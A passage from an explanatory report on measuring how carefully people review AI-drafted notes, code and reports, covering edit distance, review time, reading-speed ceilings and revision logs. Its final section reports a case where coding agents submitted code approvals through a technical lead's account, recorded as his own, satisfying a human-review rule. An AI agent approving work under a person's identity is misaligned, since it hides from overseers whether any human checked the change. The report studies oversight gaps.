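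It is also useful to count additions and deletions separately. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) studied 248 patient visits at a hospital in Melbourne. Clinicians added 18,140 words to the drafts and deleted 2,274. The median note gained 50 words, and the median number of deletions was zero. The paper lists the company that supplied the software among the authors' affiliations.

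Of 872 additions, 722 (83%) recorded information that was in the transcript of the visit but that the software had left out of the draft. These edits are good evidence that the clinician remembered the visit and knew what the note should contain, but weaker evidence that she checked the existing text, because a doctor can add her plan to the end of a note without reading the beginning.

The same edits can also give very different percentages, depending on what is measured. By the formula used at Davis, clinicians changed about 38% of the text in the Melbourne notes. But they deleted only 5% of the AI system's words, so one could equally report that 95% were kept. The word counts are approximate. The 44,589 words in the drafts, plus additions and minus deletions, come to 60,455, but Akhlaghi and colleagues report 54,140 words in the final notes. On either total, clinicians added more words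 than they deleted.

### How much depends on the editor

The physicians at Davis saw different patients and worked in different specialties, so their averages mix differences between doctors with differences between drafts. An experiment can separate them by assigning texts at random. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) did this with 297 people who had studied computer science. Each participant edited three research abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of the three, chosen at random. Some received the published, human-written abstracts and others received versions written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants in each group where the text came from.

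| | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written: average edit distance in characters | 310 | 248 |
| Human-written: share accepted | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI-written: average edit distance in characters | 245 | 211 |
| AI-written: share accepted | 70.6% | 77.3% |

People made the most changes to human-written abstracts whose source they didn't know, although these had been published at leading conferences. Telling people that a human had written the text reduced the average edit distance by a fifth (p = 0.045), even though the text was the same. The reduction for AI-written abstracts was smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). None of the differences in acceptance was significant at the 5% level.

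Hazra and colleagues found that, in the groups that didn't know the source, most of the variation in editing came from the editors' individual habits and almost none from differences between the abstracts. People also made fewer changes to abstracts they found more readable. That is reasonable when editing for style but a poor way to look for errors, since a fluent sentence can be false.

A doctor checking a patient's note has less freedom over the content than someone editing an abstract to impress reviewers. But if personal habits affect editing anywhere near as much in clinics, a physician who changes 2% of the words may read as carefully as a colleague who changes 40%. Comparing each physician with her own earlier figures would at least remove the effect of habits that stay constant. Even then, a new on-screen label saying AI wrote the draft might change how much she edits without changing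 how closely she reads.

### When unrelated drafts look half the same

Security analysts seem to edit in a more all-or-nothing way. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI system for a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. The system gathered evidence on an alert and drafted a report. An analyst then wrote their own report to close the ticket, and could reuse as much of the draft as they liked. The study covers 108 tickets from six analysts.

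The median similarity between the draft and the final text was 96.7%. The average was lower, at 85.5%, because analysts usually either kept a draft almost whole or largely replaced it. Similarity was at least 95% in 59 tickets, below 75% in 28, and between the two in 21. An organisation that tracked only the average could not tell whether a fall from 95% to 85% meant that analysts had started to make small corrections to every draft or to throw out one draft in five.

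A score of about 50% means that the analyst started again. In the ten tickets where the analyst used none of the draft's text, the median score was still 51.3%, because the draft and the final report described the same incident and so contained the same network addresses, machine names and alert signatures. The lowest quarter of tickets scored 72% or less, and even 72% is less than halfway from a complete rewrite to an unchanged draft.

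The scoring method also distorts the results. It compares the sets of words in the two reports, ignoring their order, and gives full marks whenever every word in one report also occurs in the other. An analyst can therefore delete whole sentences without lowering the score, and the most important edit was often a deletion. In 34 tickets the analyst removed the action that the AI system had recommended, such as a further response to the alert, and closed the ticket with no action. Median reuse in these tickets was 94.2%, only three points below the 97.2% in tickets where the recommendation stayed.

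Analysts based some of those decisions on knowledge that the AI system lacked. The system called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of these 26 involved the same type of network connection, which is suspicious in many organisations but ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts seem to have used real judgment, although nobody independently checked whether they were right.

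Standard wording causes similar trouble in other documents. In *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026) compared an AI system's draft of a bid for a public contract with the version a person prepared from it. The finished document shared 26% of its ten-word sequences with the blank form, because both contained the buyer's questions and instructions. After excluding this text, Yu and colleagues found that only 7.9% of the AI system's answers remained in the finished document. A hospital whose notes contain standard headings and consent statements should remove them before comparing versions, or every draft will seem better preserved than it was.

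### Better drafts leave fewer clues

As drafts improve, people have less to edit, so edit distance becomes a poorer guide even to how much work they did. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, asked 30 beginners to prepare audio descriptions, narration that tells blind and low-vision people what is happening in a video. Participants edited some drafts from a simple prompt and some from a system that followed professional guidelines. On average, they kept 67% of the drafts from the simple prompt and 93% of the better ones, by a score that covers timing and delivery as well as text.

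Levenshtein distance had a rank correlation of 0.59 with completion time for the simple drafts and 0.53 for the better ones. The linear correlation fell further, from 0.57 to 0.35. Do and colleagues attribute a similar fall in their own score mainly to low variance, because if nearly everyone changes very little, there is little variation to correlate with time. Across all 112 editing sessions the rank correlation was 0.68, higher than for either type of draft alone, probably because poor drafts took both more editing and more time. A hospital that pools notes from an old and a new version of its drafting tool could inflate its correlation in the same way.

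Beginners also missed errors while editing. One of the better drafts, for an origami video, contained an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors made the two-character correction. Participants did correct a fold wrongly described as diagonal, presumably because that error was easier to see. In experiments with planted errors, doctors have also edited a draft but left its error in place.

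Large edits could involve very little judgment. Participants deleted 664 clips from the simple drafts, and 83% of these repeated what nearby clips conveyed. Some edits also made the text less accurate, but would count as signs of careful work if we measured review by the number of changes. One participant changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although nothing on screen or in the soundtrack identified the red sauce in the video.

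### Weighting edits by meaning

One remedy is to give more weight to edits that change what the text means. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a knowledge-aware editing distance, in which factual corrections and changes of meaning count for more than surface changes. On records of people revising AI suggestions, its rank correlation with editing time was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for Levenshtein distance and 0.71 for the score that Do and colleagues developed, which includes similarity of meaning and style.

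Both weighted scores predict time better, but neither test shows that they better identify reviewers who catch errors. The weights also depend on a judgment about how important each kind of edit is, which a correlation can't determine. If a restyled word counts 1 and a corrected dose counts 10, a doctor who restyles 60 words still scores six times as high as one who corrects the dose.

Another approach compares the content of two texts and ignores their wording. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, apply this to replies to patients. They split a clinician's reply into sentences, and a language model looks for matching content in the AI draft. The clinician would have to add any content the draft lacks and delete any draft content that has no match in her reply. Recall is the percentage of her reply that the draft covers, and precision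 is the percentage of the draft she could keep. If the draft covers one of her four sentences, and she could keep one of the draft's five, recall is 25% and precision is 20%. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 22%.

The three small models that Seegmiller and colleagues tested without adaptation averaged a content score of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match, on one set of real patient messages. The score was 0.58 for matching only general themes, such as medication questions or planning. The drafts often covered suitable kinds of content but differed in the specifics. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

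This method estimates how much a clinician would edit if she insisted on the reply she would have written herself. In practice she may accept a draft that differs from it, often reasonably. The estimate could still serve as a benchmark. If clinicians who write from scratch regularly ask a question that the drafts lack, and those who start from drafts rarely add it, the drafts are probably influencing what they think to ask.

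Such methods would help most in measuring review depth by counting the drafts with a factual correction. That count could replace the count of all edited drafts in the ceiling *R*/*q*. Suppose software could establish that only 4% of the notes at Davis contained a correction of a serious error. With serious errors in 5.3% of drafts, physicians would have caught at most about 75% of them. The software would have to be very good at finding corrections, though, because any it missed could make a doctor's review look less careful than it was.

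### Drafts that nobody changed

An unedited draft has an edit distance of zero whether the reviewer found nothing to change, missed an error or signed without reading, so no weighting of edits can distinguish these cases.

Reviewers may also edit less because they worked beforehand to get a suitable draft. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they now describe examination findings aloud, or summarise the plan at the end of a visit, so that the software will record them properly. The security analysts could rewrite the instructions that controlled their AI system. Median reuse was 98.2% for drafts made with an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% for those made with the original instructions, although the two sets of tickets also differed in other ways.

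The share of unedited drafts sets an upper limit on the share that went completely unread, because a person who edits a note has normally looked at some of it. If that holds for every edited note at Davis, physicians looked at at least part of 85.1% of the measured notes and left at most 14.9% entirely unread. The limit is valid only if the software excludes text added automatically or by rule. In Melbourne, every note had to begin and end with a fixed line identifying it as AI-generated, and counting those lines as edits would make every note look reviewed. The limit also applies only to whole notes, since changing one word doesn't show that the doctor read the rest.

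Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes for signs that doctors have become less vigilant. An audit of those notes would reveal more. If serious errors were as common in the 143 unedited drafts as in the drafts that doctors rated, about eight of the 143 would contain one, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 2,500. If doctors left a draft unedited only when it was sound, the audit would find none. Finding eight would show that errors had gone uncorrected, but not whether the doctors had read the notes.

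## Time on the document

When a doctor signs an unedited draft, the time she spent on it may be the only evidence of whether she read it. Nobody can read a long note in a few seconds, so a very short time rules out a full reading. But "review time" can refer to several different measurements, some of which mostly capture things other than reading.

### Four clocks

Suppose a draft note is ready at 10:00. The doctor opens it at 16:00 and reads for two minutes without touching the mouse. She then takes a nine-minute phone call with the note still on screen, spends a minute correcting a dose, and signs at 16:12.

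| Clock | What it counts | In this example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | From submission of the draft to approval | 6 hours 12 minutes | Mostly time in a queue |
| Open time | While the draft is open on screen | 12 minutes | Includes the phone call |
| Active time | Only periods with keyboard or mouse activity | 1 to 3 minutes, depending on the rules | Can leave out reading |
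| Gaze time | Only periods when the reader's eyes are on the text | About 3 minutes | Needs an eye tracker |

Software teams pay close attention to waiting time because slow reviews hold up work. Meta (2022) reported a 1.5% increase in code changes reviewed within 24 hours after it improved the system that recommends reviewers, partly by taking their working hours into account. This improvement did not require anyone to read differently. More recently, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling at Meta, according to DX, a company that studies developer productivity, while the amount of code in each change has more than doubled in a year. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that the median wait for a first review at the software company Assembled rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 after its engineers adopted coding agents. Reviewers with a backlog may well spend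 less time on each change, even as the waiting time grows. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that small changes do not merge sooner, which also suggests that waiting time does not mostly reflect reading.

Active time is a closer measure of the work, but it depends on when the clock starts and which idle periods are excluded. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments. The study counted time from when a clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the note after the initial draft, and excluded idle periods of more than 60 seconds. By this rule, the doctor in the example spent one minute on her note, because she did her reading before she typed or placed the cursor.

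Completion time can also change without a change in active editing time. In the same study, clinicians completed AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier than ordinary notes for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged patients, but spent about as long actively editing them. Kashiouris and colleagues conclude that clinicians started on these notes sooner and did not edit them any faster.

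Gaze time comes closest to reading, but few workplaces record it, and a person can look at a line without thinking about it.

### Too fast to have been read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The average speed for silently reading English non-fiction was 238 words per minute, and most adults read between 175 and 300. Eye movements limit reading speed because the eyes take in text only when they pause. Brysbaert cites a rough estimate that readers pause four times per second and see about seven letters clearly each time, which comes to 280 words per minute.

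This gives a ceiling on coverage. If a draft has *W* words, the reviewer had it open for *t* minutes, and nobody reads faster than *v* words per minute, then

share of the draft read ≤ *v*·*t*/*W*.

At a generous 400 words per minute, a doctor who approves a 600-word note after 20 seconds can have read at most 133 words, or about 22% of it. The choice of speed affects the percentage but not the conclusion:

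| Assumed speed (words per minute) | Most she could read in 20 seconds | Time needed for all 600 words |
|---|---|---|
| 238 (average) | 13% | 2 min 31 s |
| 300 (top of the usual range) | 17% | 2 min |
| 400 (generous) | 22% | 1 min 30 s |
| 650 (one estimate for scanning a text for particular words) | 36% | 55 s |
| 1,000 (impossible without severe loss of understanding) | 56% | 36 s |

Open time suits this calculation best of the four clocks. The ceiling is valid only if *t* is at least as long as the time the doctor spent reading. Waiting time meets this condition too, but it is usually so long that the ceiling exceeds 100%. Active time does not meet it, because it can leave out minutes of reading and make a doctor's review look less thorough than it was.

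A reviewer may still have spent far too little time to check a note carefully, even if the note passes this test. Some of the reading tests that Brysbaert describes come close to proofreading, because students had to mark an awkward word in each short paragraph. They read about 309 words per minute on very easy text. On two tests with college-level text, they averaged 212 words per minute, and the slowest group averaged 130. At those speeds, a 600-word note takes roughly three to four and a half minutes.

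Comparing the note with its source transcript takes longer still. At an audiobook's pace of 140 to 180 words per minute, a fifteen-minute visit would produce a transcript of 2,100 to 2,700 words, which would take nine to eleven minutes to read.

### Minimum times in exam research

Exam researchers have used minimum times for years to detect rapid guessing, in which students click on answers without considering the question. Wise and Kong (2005) is a standard reference for response time effort, the percentage of a student's answers that took long enough to count as real attempts. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses a threshold of five seconds per question and describes a common rule that drops students who guessed on more than 10% of questions. If a doctor signed 30 of 200 notes in under five seconds each, her response time effort would be 85%, and the rule would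 exclude her.

A fixed threshold is crude when drafts vary in length. Another method sets the threshold at a percentage of the average time, and *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* gives 10%, 15% and 20% as examples. This works badly if everyone is speeding up. Suppose doctors spend an average of two minutes on a note, which makes a 10% threshold 12 seconds. If the average falls to 40 seconds a year later, the threshold falls to four seconds and no longer flags an eight-second approval that it would have flagged the year before. A threshold based on reading speed avoids this problem because it depends only on the length of the text.

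*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* found in simulations that time thresholds tended to miss rapid guesses more than they wrongly flagged real attempts. In one setting, about a quarter of the simulated rapid guesses took longer than a typical serious answer. The paper questions whether real students would guess so slowly, but a doctor could easily leave a note open while she makes coffee and then sign it unread.

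An exam also has an answer key, which researchers can use to test their thresholds. According to *Mutual Information as a Tool for Optimal Classification* (2026), one common method assumes that rapid guesses are correct only at the rate expected by chance. A hospital has no such key for its drafts unless somebody audits them or plants errors.

### Fast approvals in real records

Approvals that are provably too fast seem rare in public code review. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 public projects and counted 509 approvals that arrived before anyone could have read the change, or about one for every 153 requests. Reviewsaur sells a tool that summarises code changes and quizzes people on them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that review is poor. The count also depends on how fast people read code, and Brysbaert's reading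 speeds are for prose.

The true number of unread approvals could easily be much higher. GitHub's public records show when someone submitted a change and when someone approved it, but not how long the reviewer had it on screen. A count based on those times would miss a reviewer who ignored a request for three hours and then approved it without looking. It could also wrongly include a colleague who had helped write the change and already knew it well.

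Reviewsaur's headline figure covers many more approvals but is weaker evidence. It found that 62% of approvals came with no comment or question, after excluding trivial changes and the work of bots. It acknowledges that reviewers may have discussed some of these changes in person or over chat. For 41 projects with data from all three years, the share was 56.6% in 2019, 50% in 2022 and 63.8% in 2026. Reviewsaur describes the period before 2022 as flat because its measure of change within each project differed by only 0.8 points. But the overall share fell by 6.6 points in those years, so part of the later rise may reverse that fall.

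A much larger case, from before AI drafting was common, involved the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system that compared patients' diagnoses with lists of accepted tests and procedures and flagged any mismatch. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

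The average time per case limits how many cases could have had a careful review. The share of cases that received at least *m* seconds cannot exceed the average time divided by *m*. For 300,000 claims, an average of 1.2 seconds comes to 100 hours in total. If reading a claim properly takes two minutes, doctors could have properly read at most 3,000 of them, or 1%. The average doesn't show how the time was distributed, so it can't rule out that a few claims had a thorough review. The same 100 hours would also have allowed 20 minutes each for 300 claims and no time for the rest.

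An organisation that doesn't record review times can still roughly estimate the time available per case from the number of cases. One Cigna doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. If she worked 160 hours and did nothing else, she had an average of less than ten seconds for each.

### Reading that the clock misses

The ceiling on coverage holds only if the reviewer did all of her reading on the screen that the software timed. In the emergency departments that Kashiouris and colleagues studied, clinicians could also use the scribe through a phone app. If a doctor read her draft there, the health record system would not have counted that time. A programmer may also download a change and test it on her own computer, then return to the website for a few seconds to approve it. Before an organisation treats a fast approval as an unread one, it should find out where else people can see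 the draft.

Parallel windows can make time on document overstate reading time. Suppose a doctor opens 50 notes of 600 words each at 17:00 and signs the last at 18:00. Each note may have been open long enough to read, but together they contain 30,000 words, and at 400 words per minute she could have read only 24,000 in the hour, or 80%. The ceiling on words read should therefore apply to the whole session. Counting only the window in use would avoid the overlap, but it would miss time a doctor spends reading the draft on one monitor while scrolling through test results on another.

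The time a review needs also depends on how much of the text the reviewer already knows. If 350 of the 600 words are standard wording or come from a note that the doctor wrote last month, she has only 250 new words to read. In 20 seconds she could have read up to 53% of the new text, compared with 22% of the whole note. Similarly, a code reviewer who has already read an earlier version of a change may reasonably read only the lines that differ. Dividing by the number of new words is therefore fairer, although an old sentence can still be wrong for today's patient.

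### What extra time can find

Enough time to read a draft does not guarantee that the reviewer will find its errors. A simple model shows how the catch rate might grow with time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes it from search theory, where Koopman published the formula in 1946. Suppose that an error the reviewer hasn't found yet is as likely to turn up in the next minute as in any earlier one. The share of errors still hidden then shrinks by the same proportion every minute, and the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

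*s*(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%. With a draft error rate of 10%, the escaped errors would fall from ten per 100 unchecked drafts to 3.7 after five minutes on each draft and 1.4 after ten.

A manager who knows only *V* can't work out the catch rate, because κ varies with the reviewer, the draft and the kind of error. A tired reviewer, or one with no source to compare the draft with, might have a κ of 20 minutes:

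| Minutes of checking | Errors found if κ = 5 | Errors found if κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 63% | 22% |
| 10 | 86% | 39% |
| 20 | 98% | 63% |

In the formula, Lijo also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, and that the reviewer searches steadily for all *V* minutes, reading the whole draft without stopping at the first problem. The recorded time must also all be spent checking. If a doctor spends half of a ten-minute session improving the style, she has checked for only five minutes, and with a κ of five her expected catch rate is 63% instead of 86%.

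Lijo, who uses the curve to work out how much checking is worthwhile, also tries other shapes. In one, the chance per minute of finding a hidden error falls over time, as it would if obvious errors turned up first. In another it rises, as it might if the reviewer needed time to understand the case. If the average time to find an error stays at five minutes, one minute of checking finds 47% of errors on the first curve and 3% on the second, compared with 18% in the basic model. Estimates for very short reviews therefore depend heavily on the curve's shape, which nobody is likely to know.

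All of these curves approach 100%, which implies that a reviewer with enough time would find any error. That is doubtful for AI drafts. If the software leaves out a symptom that the doctor has also forgotten, and the recording no longer exists, she may not notice the omission however long she spends on the note.

### More time and fewer flaws found

Longer reviews can coincide with worse detection of flaws. The software company Atlassian asked 903 office workers to evaluate a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. Some read a rough version and others read one polished by AI. Researchers had planted two basic flaws in the proposal. It included a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests. Readers of the polished version spent 62% more time reviewing than readers of the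 rough one, but were 22% less likely to flag the missing plan and 15% less likely to flag the bad measure.

Extra length probably explains only a little of the extra time. Atlassian also reports that people read the polished version 31% more slowly. If that means 31% fewer words per minute, a text of the same length would take 45% more time to read. The polished version would then need to be only about 12% longer to account for the rest.

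Polishing raised κ in the detection curve. Atlassian reports relative differences but not the underlying catch rates, so we can only illustrate the size of the change. If readers of the rough version had found the first flaw 63% of the time in five minutes, readers of the polished version would have found it 49% of the time in about eight. That would mean κ rose from five minutes to about twelve.

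A dashboard that used time to measure care would rank readers of the polished version as the better reviewers. They may have missed flaws partly because the document looked finished. When Atlassian gave a third group the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and an explicit request for feedback, the effect of the polish almost disappeared. Managers and older workers found the flaws about equally well with or without the polish, so extra time may mean different things for different people.

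Active editing time barely changed in the emergency departments. Kashiouris and colleagues compared each of 164 clinicians' AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's ordinary notes. The median time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. The median difference within clinicians was 0.17 minutes (about ten seconds), with a 95% confidence interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more.

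The similar times don't show that clinicians checked AI drafts as carefully as their own writing. For ordinary notes, timing began only after clinicians had written or dictated a first version, so they already knew what it said. For AI-assisted notes, they spent the same time on text they had not written. Clinicians also chose which visits to record with the scribe, and Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess whether the finished notes were accurate. They report that clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note, but much of the reduction may have come from the first version, so it doesn't show that reading replaced typing.

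Medians are also a poor way to detect unread notes. A fast reader could read more than 7,000 words in 19.2 minutes, so the typical note had ample time. But a clinician could sign two of every five notes within seconds and still have a median of 19 minutes. The fastest approvals matter most here, and studies often remove them. Kashiouris and colleagues excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, treating them as missing or implausible data. Some of these zeros were probably recording faults, but a doctor who signed a draft without clicking in it could also have produced one.

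Fuster-Casanovas, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, used a similar filter in primary care clinics in Catalonia. Clinicians pressed a button to start and end each review, and the average review took 15.2% of the visit, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit. To remove spurious values, the analysis left out reviews shorter than ten seconds or 2% of the visit, and those longer than half the visit. This is sensible for estimating how long a normal review takes, but it removes every approval made in under ten seconds. A hospital that wants to know whether doctors still read their drafts should count these short reviews separately and examine a sample of them.

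## Revision logs and activity records

A revision log is a time-stamped record of edits, versions, comments and approvals. Edit distance and time on document each reduce a review to one total, while a log keeps the order of events and where in the document each one happened. It can show that a doctor edited only the first paragraph, or that she went back to an earlier passage before signing. Together with the audit log of a health record system, it can also show whether she opened the patient's chart before approving the draft.

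### Two reviews with the same totals

Here are the invented logs of two doctors, who each review a 600-word draft note with four sections: history, medication, test results and plan. Each edit replaces words one for one, and neither doctor changes the same word twice.

| Time | Dr Adams | Dr Brook |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Opens the draft | Opens the draft |
| 0:15 | | Replaces six words in the first paragraph |
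| 0:40 | | Replaces six more words in the first paragraph |
| 1:10 | Replaces two words in the history | |
| 1:25 | Opens the patient's medication list | |
| 1:50 | Returns to the draft and corrects a dose (one word) | |
| 2:40 | Opens the latest blood test | |
| 3:10 | Returns and replaces three words in the test results | |
| 4:20 | Replaces four words in the plan | |
| 5:10 | Goes back to the medication section and replaces two words | |
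| 6:00 | Signs | Signs |

Both doctors changed 12 words, or 2% of the draft, and both had it open for six minutes, so a dashboard of totals would show no difference between them. The log gives much better evidence of review for Dr Adams than for the other doctor. She edited all four sections and opened two sources. She opened the medication list just before correcting the dose, so she probably made the correction after comparing the draft with the list. If she had opened the list only after signing, it could not have contributed to her review.

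Dr Brook finished editing within a minute, and the log then contains nothing for more than five minutes. He may have read the rest of the note twice and found nothing to change, or he may have left the room. The whole note takes about two and a half minutes to read at an average speed, so he had time for either.

Reading speed gives an upper bound on how much of a draft someone read, and a revision log can add a lower bound if we assume that people read every paragraph they edit. If the paragraphs that Dr Adams edited contain 360 words, she read at least 60% of the draft. If the only paragraph Dr Brook edited, the first, has 60 words, he read at least 10%. The upper bound is 100% for both, so he could have read anywhere from 10% to 100%. The log contains little evidence that he reviewed the draft well, but that doesn't mean he reviewed it badly.

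### Where the edits fall

An organisation needs only the draft and the final version to find out where edits fall. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections from 241 clinicians in California. It counted everyday medical terms, such as "high blood pressure", and clinical ones, such as "hypertension".

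| Section of the note | Everyday terms deleted per note | Share of the draft's everyday terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| History of present illness | 18.75 | 43.5% |
| Assessment and plan | 13.24 | 34.7% |
| Results | 5.26 | 73.1% |
| Physical exam | 3.43 | 59.4% |

The history had the most deletions, but clinicians deleted a much larger share of the terms in the results. A map of edits should therefore adjust for the length of each section, or long sections will nearly always seem to get the most attention. Neither column shows which section clinicians read most closely, because the plan may have contained less that they wanted to remove.

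A pattern across many notes is more informative than a single note. Of 207 clinicians with more than ten sections each, four left the number of terms unchanged in every section. An audit could sensibly start with those four, although they may have made corrections that this count misses, such as changing a dose.

Reviewers can also edit the right part of a document without improving it much. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians checked notes written by an AI system and by other clinicians. They most often edited the plan, where errors can directly affect treatment, changing it in 50% to 60% of cases. But many edits only shortened the notes, and an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after editing.

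In code review, comments show where reviewers concentrated. GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically by default, and *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 multi-file pull requests. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, if half the files in a two-file request receive a comment, about 29% would in a 12-file request. The paper also cites an experiment with 106 participants in which a bug in the first file was 64% more likely to be found than one in the last. Ten comments may therefore look like a thorough review even if all of them are in the first two files.

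It is less clear that comments lead to better code. Files that received comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This doesn't show that the comments were useless, because reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which tend to have more bugs anyway. The measure of bugs is also so broad that 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position counted as having a bug.

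### Opening the source

Checking a statement against its source usually means opening the source, which an audit log records. The log is stronger evidence when the source was not opened. A doctor who opened a test result may not have compared it with the draft, but one who never opened it could only have checked the draft from memory or from a copy elsewhere. If doctors opened the medication list in 30 of 100 reviews, they compared the draft with that list in at most 30. The count has to include openings during the visit, because a doctor who studied the list then may not need it again an hour later.

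In the Cigna case described earlier, ProPublica reported that the insurer's doctors could reject claims without opening the patient's file, which Cigna denied. One rejected claim was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial in a letter that referred to his records. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. Access to the records made a proper review possible, but two doctors who had that access still reached opposite conclusions.

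Software can record source checks in more detail if it links each sentence to its origin. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* tested a tool that lets clinicians click a sentence in an AI-written summary to see the notes behind it. Clinicians said it helped them verify selected, clinically important statements. A log of those clicks would record spot-checking fairly directly, because it would show which sentences a clinician had looked up.

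Most people may look up very little. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a study of chatbots that cite sources, reports that ChatGPT had the highest rates of users hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). These were ordinary users, not professionals with a duty to check, so the rates may not carry over to clinics. A log that records only clicks would miss some checks, because the preview a user sees when hovering can be enough to show that a citation is irrelevant.

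Not opening a source shouldn't count against a reviewer if the source was unavailable. Some AI scribes delete their recordings early, so a hospital should log whether the recording was still available when the doctor signed the note.

### What keystrokes add

Comparing a draft with the final version shows where the text changed, but not in what order. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used a record of every keystroke to reanalyse the experiment in which people edited human-written and AI-written research abstracts. They excluded 22 sessions in which they judged that the participant had used AI to edit, leaving 869 editing logs with 236,033 edits.

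A single keystroke means little by itself, so they grouped the edits into bursts. A new burst began when the editor paused for more than two seconds or moved to a different part of the text, with adjustments for cases such as a pause in the middle of a word. The result was 3,941 bursts, or between four and five per log. They described each burst in four ways:

- the pauses before and during it
- the movement of the cursor
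- the mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions
- its scope, from a word to a sentence or more

A clustering algorithm sorted the bursts into 16 types. The researchers named these by hand and grouped them into four families. Substitution (replacing text in place) accounted for 30% of bursts, expansion (adding text) for 28%, pruning (removing text) for 23%, and restructuring (reworking a larger passage with several kinds of edit) for 19%.

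The median burst lasted 16 seconds, and the median pause before a burst was 34 seconds. At an average reading speed, 34 seconds is enough to read about 135 words, a large part of a typical abstract. Much of the reading may therefore have happened between bursts, when nothing was logged, but the editor may equally have spent that time deciding what to write.

The bursts showed a change that was barely visible in edit distance. When editors with at least a master's degree, who made up 37% of the data, knew that an abstract was AI-written, restructuring fell by about 16 percentage points and substitution rose by about 19. When they knew that a human had written it, restructuring rose by 11 points and substitution fell by 18. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI-written text. Another possible reason is that these editors saw less point in reorganising a text that nobody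 had worked hard on. Either way, replacing words is different work from reorganising an argument, even if both change the same number of characters.

Editors also improved the weakest passages most and tended to make the strongest ones worse, according to automatic scores for qualities such as structure and coherence. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since a passage with an unusually low score will tend to score higher after almost any change. The scores measure how well a text is written, not whether it is true, so the study can't show which pattern of bursts is typical of reviewers who catch errors.

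### An account is not a person

Every entry in a log belongs to an account, but the account's owner may not have performed the action it records. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) documents this problem at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change before it was merged into the main version of its code. All 263 merges in the study, which covered October 3 to 16, 2026, met this rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by the lead. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried markers of agent work.

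Manji could establish this only because the lead's computer still held transcripts of the sessions in which agents issued the approval commands. The transcripts did not show who had decided to approve. Manji made some of the decisions and let an agent pass them on, left others to agents, and kept no record of which were which. We therefore can't conclude that a human decision was missing in all 71 cases, or in any particular one.

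An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges, but may not have read all the code. Manji asked the company's two engineers to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether they read and understood every changed line. One answered 3 and the other 4. The first engineer explained that review agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks their findings and decides what to post. An approval from this engineer is good evidence that somebody checked what the agents found, but an error the agents missed could easily get past the engineer too.

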